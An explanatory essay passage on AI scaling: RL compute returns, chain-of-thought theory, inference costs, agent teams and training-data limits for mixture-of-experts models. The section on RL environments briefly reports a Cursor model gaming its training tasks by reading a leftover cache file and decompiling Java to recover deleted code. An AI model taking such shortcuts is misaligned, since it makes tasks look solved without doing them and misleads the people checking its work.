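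Newer data allow a rough check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text, does not reflect what RL adds. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the scores he uses from a composite capability index. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that GPT-4o and o3 also have roughly the same loss.

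According to Ord, GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. It scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The o3 model had ten times as much RL as o1 and scores 6.5 points higher. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in pretraining should improve performance as much as three tenfold increases in RL, but here it matches only about one and a half. The comparison is loose because GPT-4o is not the original GPT-4 and o3 had other improvements besides more RL. Still, it gives some reason to think that RL was more effective relative to pretraining than Ord's estimate implies.

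Distillation also weakens the estimate, because a company doesn't have to repeat a large RL run for every model. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with an RL stage that Epoch AI puts at under 1% of the base model's pretraining compute. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was under 0.01%. Both models had first learned to imitate traces from other reasoning models, which gave them a training signal at every token. Distillation can copy existing abilities with little compute, but some model has to develop them first. Epoch AI also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle.

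### An S-curve measured in the open

Khatri and colleagues produced much better public data than OpenAI's charts. In a study run largely at Meta, they spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on RL for language models, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They set 1,000 problems aside, and after every 100 training steps they measured how often the model solved them, with 16 attempts at each. To these scores they fitted the curve

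R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

Here C is the RL compute so far, R₀ the success rate at the start, and A the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. For their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the curve to the first half, and it closely predicted the second half. The fit gave B = 1.70 and a ceiling of 0.645, so this model would never solve much more than 64.5% of such problems on a single attempt, however long it trained.

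With B = 1.70, the model has made 2% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase can add at most the remaining 2%. The middle of this curve looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, and Ord presumes that OpenAI's lines are the middle of an S-curve. If so, RL could stop improving a fixed model well before the training becomes absurdly expensive.

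Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues also tried a power law, the usual curve for pretraining. When they fitted it to the same long run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted an eventual success rate of 100%. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, the prediction fell to 74%. The S-curve predicted 64.5% in both cases.

Several choices moved the ceiling:

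- Calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.
- Newer update rules raised it well above that of a popular variant of GRPO.
- Larger batches and longer traces raised it too, though progress was slower at first.

Other choices mostly changed how fast the model got there. These included how the program averages over answers, how it scales their advantages, and whether the chips that generate answers have to wait for the chips that update the model.

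The team combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and then removed them one at a time. Most removals hardly changed the ceiling, and even going back to the older update rule or the lower precision made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. These fixes therefore seem to overlap, and a recipe that already works well may have few large gains of this kind left. Using a larger base model raised the ceiling far more. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

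Epoch AI cites ScaleRL as evidence against Ord because its slope is more than twice that of the GRPO recipe, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. If a better recipe also doubled the slope in OpenAI's charts, scaling RL would be as effective as scaling inference, and a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 times more RL compute instead of Ord's 1,000,000. Ord's main conclusion would still hold, because a company that already uses equal compute for RL and pretraining would need about 500 times its total training compute to get the jump from RL, but only about 50 times to get it from pretraining.

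Nobody has tested either kind of curve over increases in compute as large as those that matter here. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, whereas ScaleRL's longest forecast covered one doubling, and the one for the larger model covered not quite a tripling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis and finds that both fit the data very well, because the plateau usually lies far beyond the compute that researchers have available. Its forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but less so in coding and planning.

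### Do better training tasks change the returns?

ScaleRL holds the training problems fixed, but companies change theirs by buying and building RL environments. Each environment consists of a task, the software the model may use and a program that scores the result. In 2025 some people expected a jump in capabilities because they thought companies had scaled up RL compute with poor environments and would see much larger returns as soon as they got good ones.

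Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He expected RL environments to improve a lot, but thought that extrapolating the existing trend already accounted for this. He argued that a steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances, each of which feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and that progress would have slowed without these advances. Better environments had probably already driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. Even if companies had neglected environments until then, improving them would take effort away from other projects that were probably almost as useful.

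He also considered whether models might soon speed up their own training by building good environments for it. He thought they would first help people build mediocre ones, so he expected the speedup to come gradually.

By his estimates, money is probably not the obstacle. The largest developers were spending up to tens of billions of dollars in 2025. A twentieth of that could come to $1 billion, enough for a million environments at $1,000 each. He guessed that training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000 in compute, so it would be reasonable to spend a similar amount on making the task.

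Companies have since moved in this direction. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that by February 2026 Scale AI, which supplies training data to companies including Meta and Google DeepMind, was working mostly on RL. Cursor found that its model came to solve most of the problems it was given during training. A model learns as little from problems it always solves as from problems it never solves, so Cursor selected and created harder tasks as training went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model being trained has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result.

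This is an easy way to make many tasks, but the model learned to cheat on some of them. In one case it found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered part of the deleted code. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The number of tasks therefore seems to limit progress less than their quality, which someone has to keep checking as models get better at finding shortcuts.

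Greenblatt's argument is sometimes useful to sceptics because it removes one reason to expect a sudden leap, but it doesn't support expecting a stall. He expected progress to stay fast, and thought that in about three years models would be able to do half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. Given that trend, he thought AI research was pretty unlikely to be fully automated in under three years.

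### What companies disclosed in 2026

At least one company has gone past the point where Ord expected RL to stop being worthwhile. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, until post-training had used more compute than pretraining. Scores on its internal coding benchmark kept rising, especially on hard tasks. Cursor doesn't report how quickly scores rose with compute, so its claim of "predictable intelligence improvements" is compatible with the poor returns Ord describes.

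*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Cognition, another coding company, with the same pretrained base as its predecessor and access to 100 times more RL compute. Partway through training, the model scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. If the 11% means percentage points and the run had already used all that compute, the gain was 5.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, about a third of the slope on AIME. The run was unfinished, though, so the true gain per tenfold increase could be larger.

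Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that success on training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, both for single attempts and for the best of 16. This is the pattern Ord assumed. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model had not seen in training, which is mild evidence against Ord's worry about breadth, although Meta doesn't say how different the new tasks were.

None of these disclosures gives RL's share of training compute at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, but indirect signs suggest it has grown. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described RL spending as generally small next to pretraining. In November 2026, Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* compared the resources needed for frontier post-training with those needed for pretraining in early 2023, when the cost was starting to shut out most researchers.

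RL also achieved a lot while it still used little compute. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement in its flagship models came from post-training. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Traces also got much longer over that period, so RL compute can't account for all of the improvement.

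Ord's calculation keeps the base model fixed, and he wrote that pretraining had stalled. This part of his account has held up worst. OpenAI has since published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. RL takes place after pretraining, so more RL compute can't have lowered this loss directly.

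A better base model also makes RL more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models with a lower pretraining loss perform better for any given amount of RL compute, and that this relationship becomes more regular as RL compute grows. Rush reports the same effect at Cursor in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Developers can therefore keep improving reasoning models without a millionfold increase in RL compute if their base models keep getting better.

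## How far can longer reasoning take a fixed model?

After training, a developer can still get better results by letting the model reason for longer. Ord assumes that longer reasoning can't replace better training. Mathematicians can settle part of the question by proving what a model of a given design can compute with and without intermediate steps.

### What writing out the steps makes possible

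Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A model with 100 layers can do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel within each layer, but only 100 layers can run in sequence before it writes the next token. A calculation with 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, may not fit within those layers. If the model writes down a partial result, that result becomes input to the first layer, and the calculation can continue through another 100 layers.

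Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that writing out the working line by line helps transformers even with school algebra. A transformer of constant size that does this can solve arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations of any length, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that has to answer immediately can't solve all such problems unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. The proof that it can't assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which most complexity theorists believe.

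How much a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how many tokens it may write before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyzed this relationship for an input of n tokens in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems that fit into a fixed number of parallel steps (TC⁰) |
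| About log n | Slightly more at best, and they know of no concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do |
| About n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time (P) |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. It can do tasks like tracking five cups as someone swaps them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses this example in mathematical form. Most theorists think a transformer can't track arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass, but it can if it writes about one token per swap.

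The proofs work by making the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token records one step of the machine, and the transformer uses the earlier tokens to compute where the machine is on its tape and what the tape contains. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the transformer can imitate any Turing machine if its chain of thought has no length limit.

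If a computer can do some piece of reasoning in a reasonable number of steps, some transformer can do it too by writing the steps out, so a sceptic can't argue that chain of thought is the wrong kind of computation for research. But in these proofs a mathematician chooses the parameters by hand, and training may never find them. Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on two mathematical tasks and two programming problems. The models learned to write out whole solutions and handled longer inputs than those in their training data, while models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. However, the models that wrote out solutions had learned from many correct worked examples, which don't exist for unsolved research problems.

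The proofs also assume idealized attention (the operation by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens) and place no practical limit on the length of the reasoning. Even a polynomial number of steps can be very large. If a problem of n tokens needs n³ steps, a 10,000-token problem would take a trillion tokens of reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large transformer for polynomially many steps is probably intractable in practice.

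### Paying for length again and again

Ord got his figure of traces about 30 times as long by comparing Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an October 2024 release of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its base. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic axis, and got a nearly straight line. He then measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at its own, much shorter trace length. This gap is the improvement that reinforcement learning added at a fixed length. The rest of the improvement came from longer traces.

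| Test | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer traces | Share from length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The table covers only one pair of models, and the split between the effects of training and trace length is less clean than it looks. Older models gained little from longer traces, and reinforcement learning made the extra length useful, so the 28 points on MATH are also a result of training. The table does show that getting those points requires a long trace every time.

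Whether that is a bad deal depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a company can get the same improvement by spending another $90 million on training or by raising the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 30 cents. Training is cheaper after about 310 million answers. A popular chatbot reaches that number quickly, but a laboratory with a few thousand hard research questions never will, so it would be better off paying for longer reasoning. Ord's cost argument is stronger against reasoning models as a mass product than against their use in AI research, where a single good answer can be worth a great deal.

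Longer reasoning can't fully replace training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an August 2026 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute. That is close to the factor of 32 implied by the ratio Ord borrowed for his estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning. But among models from each release period MIRI examined, performance leveled off past some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given amount of inference compute. Larger models also gained more from each token on long, hard tasks.

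Total spending per task is also a poor measure of how expensive AI is becoming, because the tasks are growing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this cause of rising spending from the use of more compute on tasks of the same size. If a model once did a $100 job for $5 of compute and its successor does a $10,000 job for $500, spending has risen a hundredfold but is still 5% of what a person would charge. Compute costs become a barrier only if they rise as a share of the human price.

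The evidence on that share is mixed. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This number rose as a power law of the time a skilled person would need, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task twice as long takes twice the tokens and the share stays constant, while a smaller exponent makes it fall. But AISI also gives rounded examples of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. An hour is only 60 times as long as a minute but takes roughly 1,000 times the tokens in these examples, so the share would rise steeply. The power law and the examples are hard to reconcile, and falling prices per token could offset the growth in tokens under either.

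### Reasoning for longer than in training

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organization Forethought, Tillman (2026) asks what happens when a model reasons for longer than it did during training. If reinforcement learning used traces of up to 100,000 tokens, the model might improve with length up to that point and then stop, so that a million tokens would be no better. It might instead keep improving, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

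A single enormous training task would distort this definition, since a model learns little from one example. Tillman therefore sets N so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use at most N. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers.

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model improves until it has used 20 times N, its ceiling is 20.
- The slope p compares the gains beyond N with the earlier trend f. At a larger amount of compute C, it is the number for which the actual score equals f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)].

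Suppose a model scores 50% at N and the trend predicts 60% at ten times N. An actual score of 60% would mean a slope of 1, 55% would mean 0.5, and 50% would mean 0, or no extrapolation.

Extrapolation to longer reasoning matters for automating research because long tasks are hard to train on. An attempt that runs to a million tokens may give reinforcement learning only one bit of information, and there are few checkable projects that take months. If a model can learn on short tasks and then work on much longer ones, developers don't have to train it at every length they want to use.

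Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 probably stopped improving once their reasoning reached about the length used in training, and that companies began to master extrapolation only in the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some fields. He expects high ceilings to be easier to achieve in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check its progress. He believes that in many cases there may be no absolute ceiling, or the ceiling may be a thousand to a million times N.

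His claim is hard to check from outside, because companies don't publish how much compute they spend on each training task. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best recent models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite only after using 10 million tokens or more, and the newest models were still improving beyond 100 million. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones. That could be because companies had learned to make models extrapolate, or because they had started training on longer tasks, so the measurements don't settle whether he is right.

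Either way, the gains are large. With twenty times the tokens, models completed tasks seven times as long, a much faster improvement than the logarithmic one on AIME. Some of the slowdown on AIME occurs because scores can't go above 100%. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score leveled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

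### The puzzles that models could not finish

The best-known claim of a hard limit comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player has three pegs and must move a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves.

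Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles but did worse on medium ones. Past a certain difficulty, both kinds solved none. Near that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that the experiment measured the test conditions. At about 8 tokens per move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks take 65,528 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Even with a high enough token limit, a model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would get them all right only 44% of the time. In an earlier critique, Alex Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution.

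Khan and colleagues then let models write and run code. Without code, OpenAI's o4-mini failed a river-crossing puzzle with five pairs of travelers and sometimes declared it impossible. With code, it solved one with twenty pairs. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, detected the failure and switched to another method. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also had a wrong plan for twenty pairs, but it ran the plan without detecting the mistake.

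These few conversations can't show how often models succeed, and the token limit doesn't explain why the original models cut their reasoning short well before reaching it. Still, the collapse looks like a limit on carrying out thousands of steps by hand. That makes it weak evidence about research, because a researcher would write a ten-line program to carry out those steps.

A more recent paper, *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026), argues that the architecture itself imposes a limit. It tested twelve models on tasks that required tracking a changing state. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% after 19 to 31 steps. On one such test, models with tools scored 76–94%, while models that relied on chain of thought scored 17–42%. Further training on reasoning traces of the best length raised accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

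In Yiu's error model, accuracy also falls faster than it would with a constant error rate per step, because the exponent contains a term that grows with the square of the number of steps. If accuracy is 50% at 25 steps, a constant error rate would give 25% at 50 steps, while the squared term alone would give about 6%.

This result seems to conflict with the theorems, which show that a transformer can track such a state indefinitely. They could both be true, because real attention is less exact than the idealized kind. But a small gain from one kind of further training is weak evidence that no training would help. In practice, tools already solve most of the problem, though they can't easily hold state that no program represents, such as the assumptions behind a half-finished argument.

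### Errors that compound

The same arithmetic gives a more general argument against long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes n steps with probability

pⁿ.

If each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, a 100-step chain has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 1,000-step chain has about a 0.004% chance. On this view, longer reasoning eventually becomes counterproductive, because every extra step is another chance to go wrong.

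The formula also shows that small gains in per-step accuracy make much longer tasks feasible. A model with 99% accuracy has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the task can be 693 steps long, and at 99.99%, about 6,900. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the feasible task ten times as long, even though the improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely show on a test of single steps.

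Self-correction changes the result even more. Suppose the model corrects a share c of its mistakes. The effective error rate per step is then (1 − p)(1 − c). With p = 99% and c = 90%, this is 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Checking uses extra tokens, which is one reason longer traces help.

A perfect check removes this limit. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is 17 million lines of Lean. A system that wrote each line with 99.99% accuracy and never corrected its mistakes would have had about a 1 in 10⁷³⁸ chance of getting every line right. Lean rejected the faulty steps, so errors slowed the work but didn't accumulate.

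Outside mathematics, the main uncertainty is the value of c. A model that has misunderstood a problem may miss its own mistake when it rereads the trace, because it checks with the same misunderstanding. A crash reveals an error in code independently of the model's judgment, but a badly chosen experiment can run without crashing. Compounding errors are therefore a serious obstacle for long tasks with poor feedback, but they don't set a fixed maximum length for reasoning.

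### What the model can still remember

Some sceptics think cost curves from ARC-AGI, François Chollet's series of tests of how well a system works out unfamiliar rules, show a limit to longer reasoning. On the first two versions, the best score rose more and more slowly once the cost per task passed a certain point. One conjecture is that a model can't keep track of enough of a long reasoning trace, which would make chain of thought impractical for working on large codebases or developing new ideas.

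Such a curve reflects the models and test software of one moment. In July 2026, two OpenAI researchers, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, showed how much the software can matter on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest material with a summary, a method known as compaction. According to MINT Research's research digest, GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, while writing only a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scores 48%.

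The model's parameters were the same in both setups. In the official setup, it kept losing what it had worked out about a game and had to work it out again. In the other setup, it solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, called the result "real and useful" but keeps such settings out of its verified scores so that every system plays under the same conditions. Chollet considers general settings fair if they are open to all users of a company's interface and the developer reports the cost. This dispute is about how to compare models and does not affect the cost-curve argument. A change in memory nearly tripled the score while reducing the amount of reasoning, so part of the apparent limit on ARC-AGI-3 lay in the software. The curves from the earlier versions may have similar causes.

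The conjecture was right, though, that memory matters. The theorems assume that a model can look back over everything it has written, but a real model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When its work is too long to fit, the model has to rely on summaries, which lose detail.

Models can now do some of this themselves. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Cabral, 2026) compared software that summarizes the history whenever the window fills up with a setup in which the model decides when and what to summarize, using tasks in document research and machine-learning engineering. With a window of 32,000 tokens, letting GPT 6.1 decide raised its score on one document test from 21% to 56%. The benefit was greatest when the window was small, and models differed widely in how well they used the option. This helps a model keep track of its work within one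 long task but doesn't give it lasting knowledge that it can use in the next.

### Teams of agents

A developer can also use inference compute to run more agents. In early 2025, Epoch AI predicted that companies would train models to work together in parallel, and compared this to an organization that grows by hiring. By September 2026, agent swarms were a main subject of *Noam Brown* (2026), Patel's interview with the OpenAI researcher.

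A team of agents can give each part of a large job its own full context window and finish the job sooner. If a job splits into 50 independent parts, 50 agents can finish it in about the time one agent needs for a single part, though the total cost is at least as high as when one agent does the whole job. Extra agents help much less when each step depends on the last. Fifty agents that each write 10,000 tokens without communicating can't do a calculation that needs 500,000 steps in a row, for the same reason that a wide layer can't replace a long chain.

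Agents can also all attempt the same problem. As with pass@k, more attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds, but someone still has to recognize which one did. Suppose 1% of the answers are correct, and a checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Only about one in six accepted answers is then correct. Adding more agents doesn't improve that proportion, but a better checker that accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers would raise it to about 91%.

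Models can also learn teamwork in training, so Tillman's distinction applies here too. A model that has practiced in teams of ten may or may not benefit from working in a team of a thousand. Tillman expects better coordination between agents and better context management to raise the ceiling on compute extrapolation.

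## Will training text run out, and do mixture-of-experts models need more of it?

Longer reasoning and larger teams of agents get more out of a given base model. A better base model would improve both, but pretraining one usually takes more text and more computing power. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov forecasts a shortage of text. The forecast depends partly on how much more text is needed to train mixture-of-experts models, now the dominant design, than ordinary ones.

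### How a mixture of experts saves computation

Each layer of an ordinary, or dense, transformer has two main parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, the experts. For each token, the layer works like this:

1. A router, itself a small trained part of the model, gives every expert a score.
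2. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores.
3. It adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

The experts and the router learn together, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts. Developers have to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) describes one method, which adjusts the router's scores after every training step so that underused experts get more tokens.

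Sparsity is the share of a layer's experts that the model doesn't use for a given token. If a layer has 256 experts and the model runs 8 of them per token, the ratio of active to total experts is 1:32 and the sparsity is about 97%. At a ratio of 1:8, the sparsity is 87.5%.

The saving follows from the usual estimate of training compute,

C = 6ND,

where D is the number of training tokens and N is the number of parameters each token passes through. The 6 stands for the multiplications and additions per parameter, both to make a prediction and to learn from it. In a mixture of experts, N counts only the active parameters, so a developer can add experts at almost no cost in FLOP. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. It matched a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same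 trillion tokens, for less than a seventh of the compute.

### From a scaling study to a data wall

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, measured how sparsity changes the best use of a training compute budget. They trained models with sparsity from 0 to 98% on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. With a fixed budget, a model with more active parameters gets fewer training tokens, so loss (prediction error) is lowest at an intermediate size. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones, and its loss fell. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the same budget covers more tokens.

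Nesov estimates from one of the study's charts that, compared with a dense model, the compute-optimal mixture of experts used about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter at 1:8 and about 6 times as many at 1:32. The total amount of text increases by less. At a fixed compute budget, a sixfold ratio means about 2.4 times (the square root of 6) as many tokens and 2.4 times fewer active parameters.

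He then needs a ratio for dense models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found about 20 tokens per parameter to be optimal at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Meta found about 40 for Llama 3 at 4 × 10²⁵. Multiplying 40 by 6 gives 240 tokens per active parameter. If r is this ratio, then N = D / r, and substituting that into C = 6ND gives

D = √(rC / 6).

For r = 240 and C = 4 × 10²⁷, the result is 400 trillion tokens for a model with 1.7 trillion active parameters. The table gives results for other ratios and budgets, in trillions of tokens.

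| Training run (FLOP) | Dense, 20 per parameter | Dense, 40 | 1:8 sparsity, 120 | 1:32 sparsity, 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ | 18 | 26 | 45 | 63 |
| 4 × 10²⁷ | 115 | 163 | 283 | 400 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 | 577 | 1,000 | 1,414 |

The two larger budgets are Nesov's estimates of what the biggest training systems of 2026 and 2028 could deliver. Companies may use much less. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took under 10²⁶ FLOP.

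Compute growth contributes more to the shortage than sparsity does. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%. The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so demand for text doubles every year. At that rate, dense models would face the same shortage about 15 months later than models with 1:32 sparsity.

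### How much text is there?

Two open-weight models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion training tokens, respectively. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 1:32 sparsity could get its 63 trillion tokens by training twice on a dataset of this size. A run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten times as much text as Llama 4 Scout used.

The raw web is bigger. Nesov estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion tokens before 2023. Much of that is spam, duplicates and page menus. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a raw web collection of 280 trillion tokens, of which a strict quality filter keeps 2.4%, or under 7 trillion.

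*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. It projects that language models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if companies train small models on far more text than is optimal. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and already allows for repetition, so counting each token five times would count the repetition twice.

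Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for the same estimate. At 240 tokens per parameter, the low end would be enough for a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the central estimate for 2.3 × 10²⁷ and the high end for 2.5 × 10²⁸. The tenfold range in text therefore produces a hundredfold range in the compute of the run that would exhaust it. If compute grows fourfold a year, it would take more than three years to cover that range, about the difference between a shortage in 2027 and one in 2030.

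### Do the ratios hold at larger scale?

Nesov's 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is four million times the largest budget that Abnar and colleagues tested. They also didn't test 1:8 or 1:32, only nearby sparsity levels such as 90% and 98%.

Tian and colleagues' separate fit gives a partial check. For a model that runs about one expert in 13, they found that the optimal number of tokens is

D = 5.22 × C^0.4905.

This formula gives about 30 trillion tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP, 180 trillion at 4 × 10²⁷ and 620 trillion at 5 × 10²⁸, roughly half of Nesov's figures. Some of the difference is due to the lower sparsity. The fit also implies that a mixture of experts needs more text than a dense model, and that the ratio grows with scale, from 1.6 at the top of the tested range to 2.7 at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Tian and colleagues used even smaller compute budgets, up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so forecasts from their formula are no more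 reliable than Nesov's.

The ratio of tokens to parameters for dense models could also rise or fall. Nesov thinks it may keep rising as datasets grow and their average quality falls. Abnar and colleagues mention earlier work by DeepSeek that suggests better data favors spending more of the budget on a larger model, so a company that filters its text harder may want fewer tokens per parameter.

A developer short of text could train a less sparse model. At 1:8, Nesov's 2026 run needs 283 trillion tokens, about 30% less than at 1:32. Scaling laws alone are a reason not to do this, since Sarkar and colleagues also found that loss kept falling as they made models sparser. But chips do less useful calculation per hour when they run a very sparse model. For one small cluster with five days of training time, Sarkar and colleagues calculated that a less sparse model would reach a lower loss than the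 sparsest one. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent, finds that the best share of active parameters falls as models grow, so developers may well continue to have a reason to train sparser models, which need more text.

### Reading the same text again

The cheapest response to a shortage is to train on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff, later the lead author of *s1*, and his colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2023. A dataset of U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, is worth as much as

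U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

tokens of fresh text, where R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With R* = 15, a dataset of 40 trillion tokens read five times is worth about 180 trillion, close to the full 200 trillion. A dataset of 100 trillion read 14 times is worth about 970 trillion instead of 1,400 trillion. However often the developer repeats the data, its value never exceeds 16 times its size.

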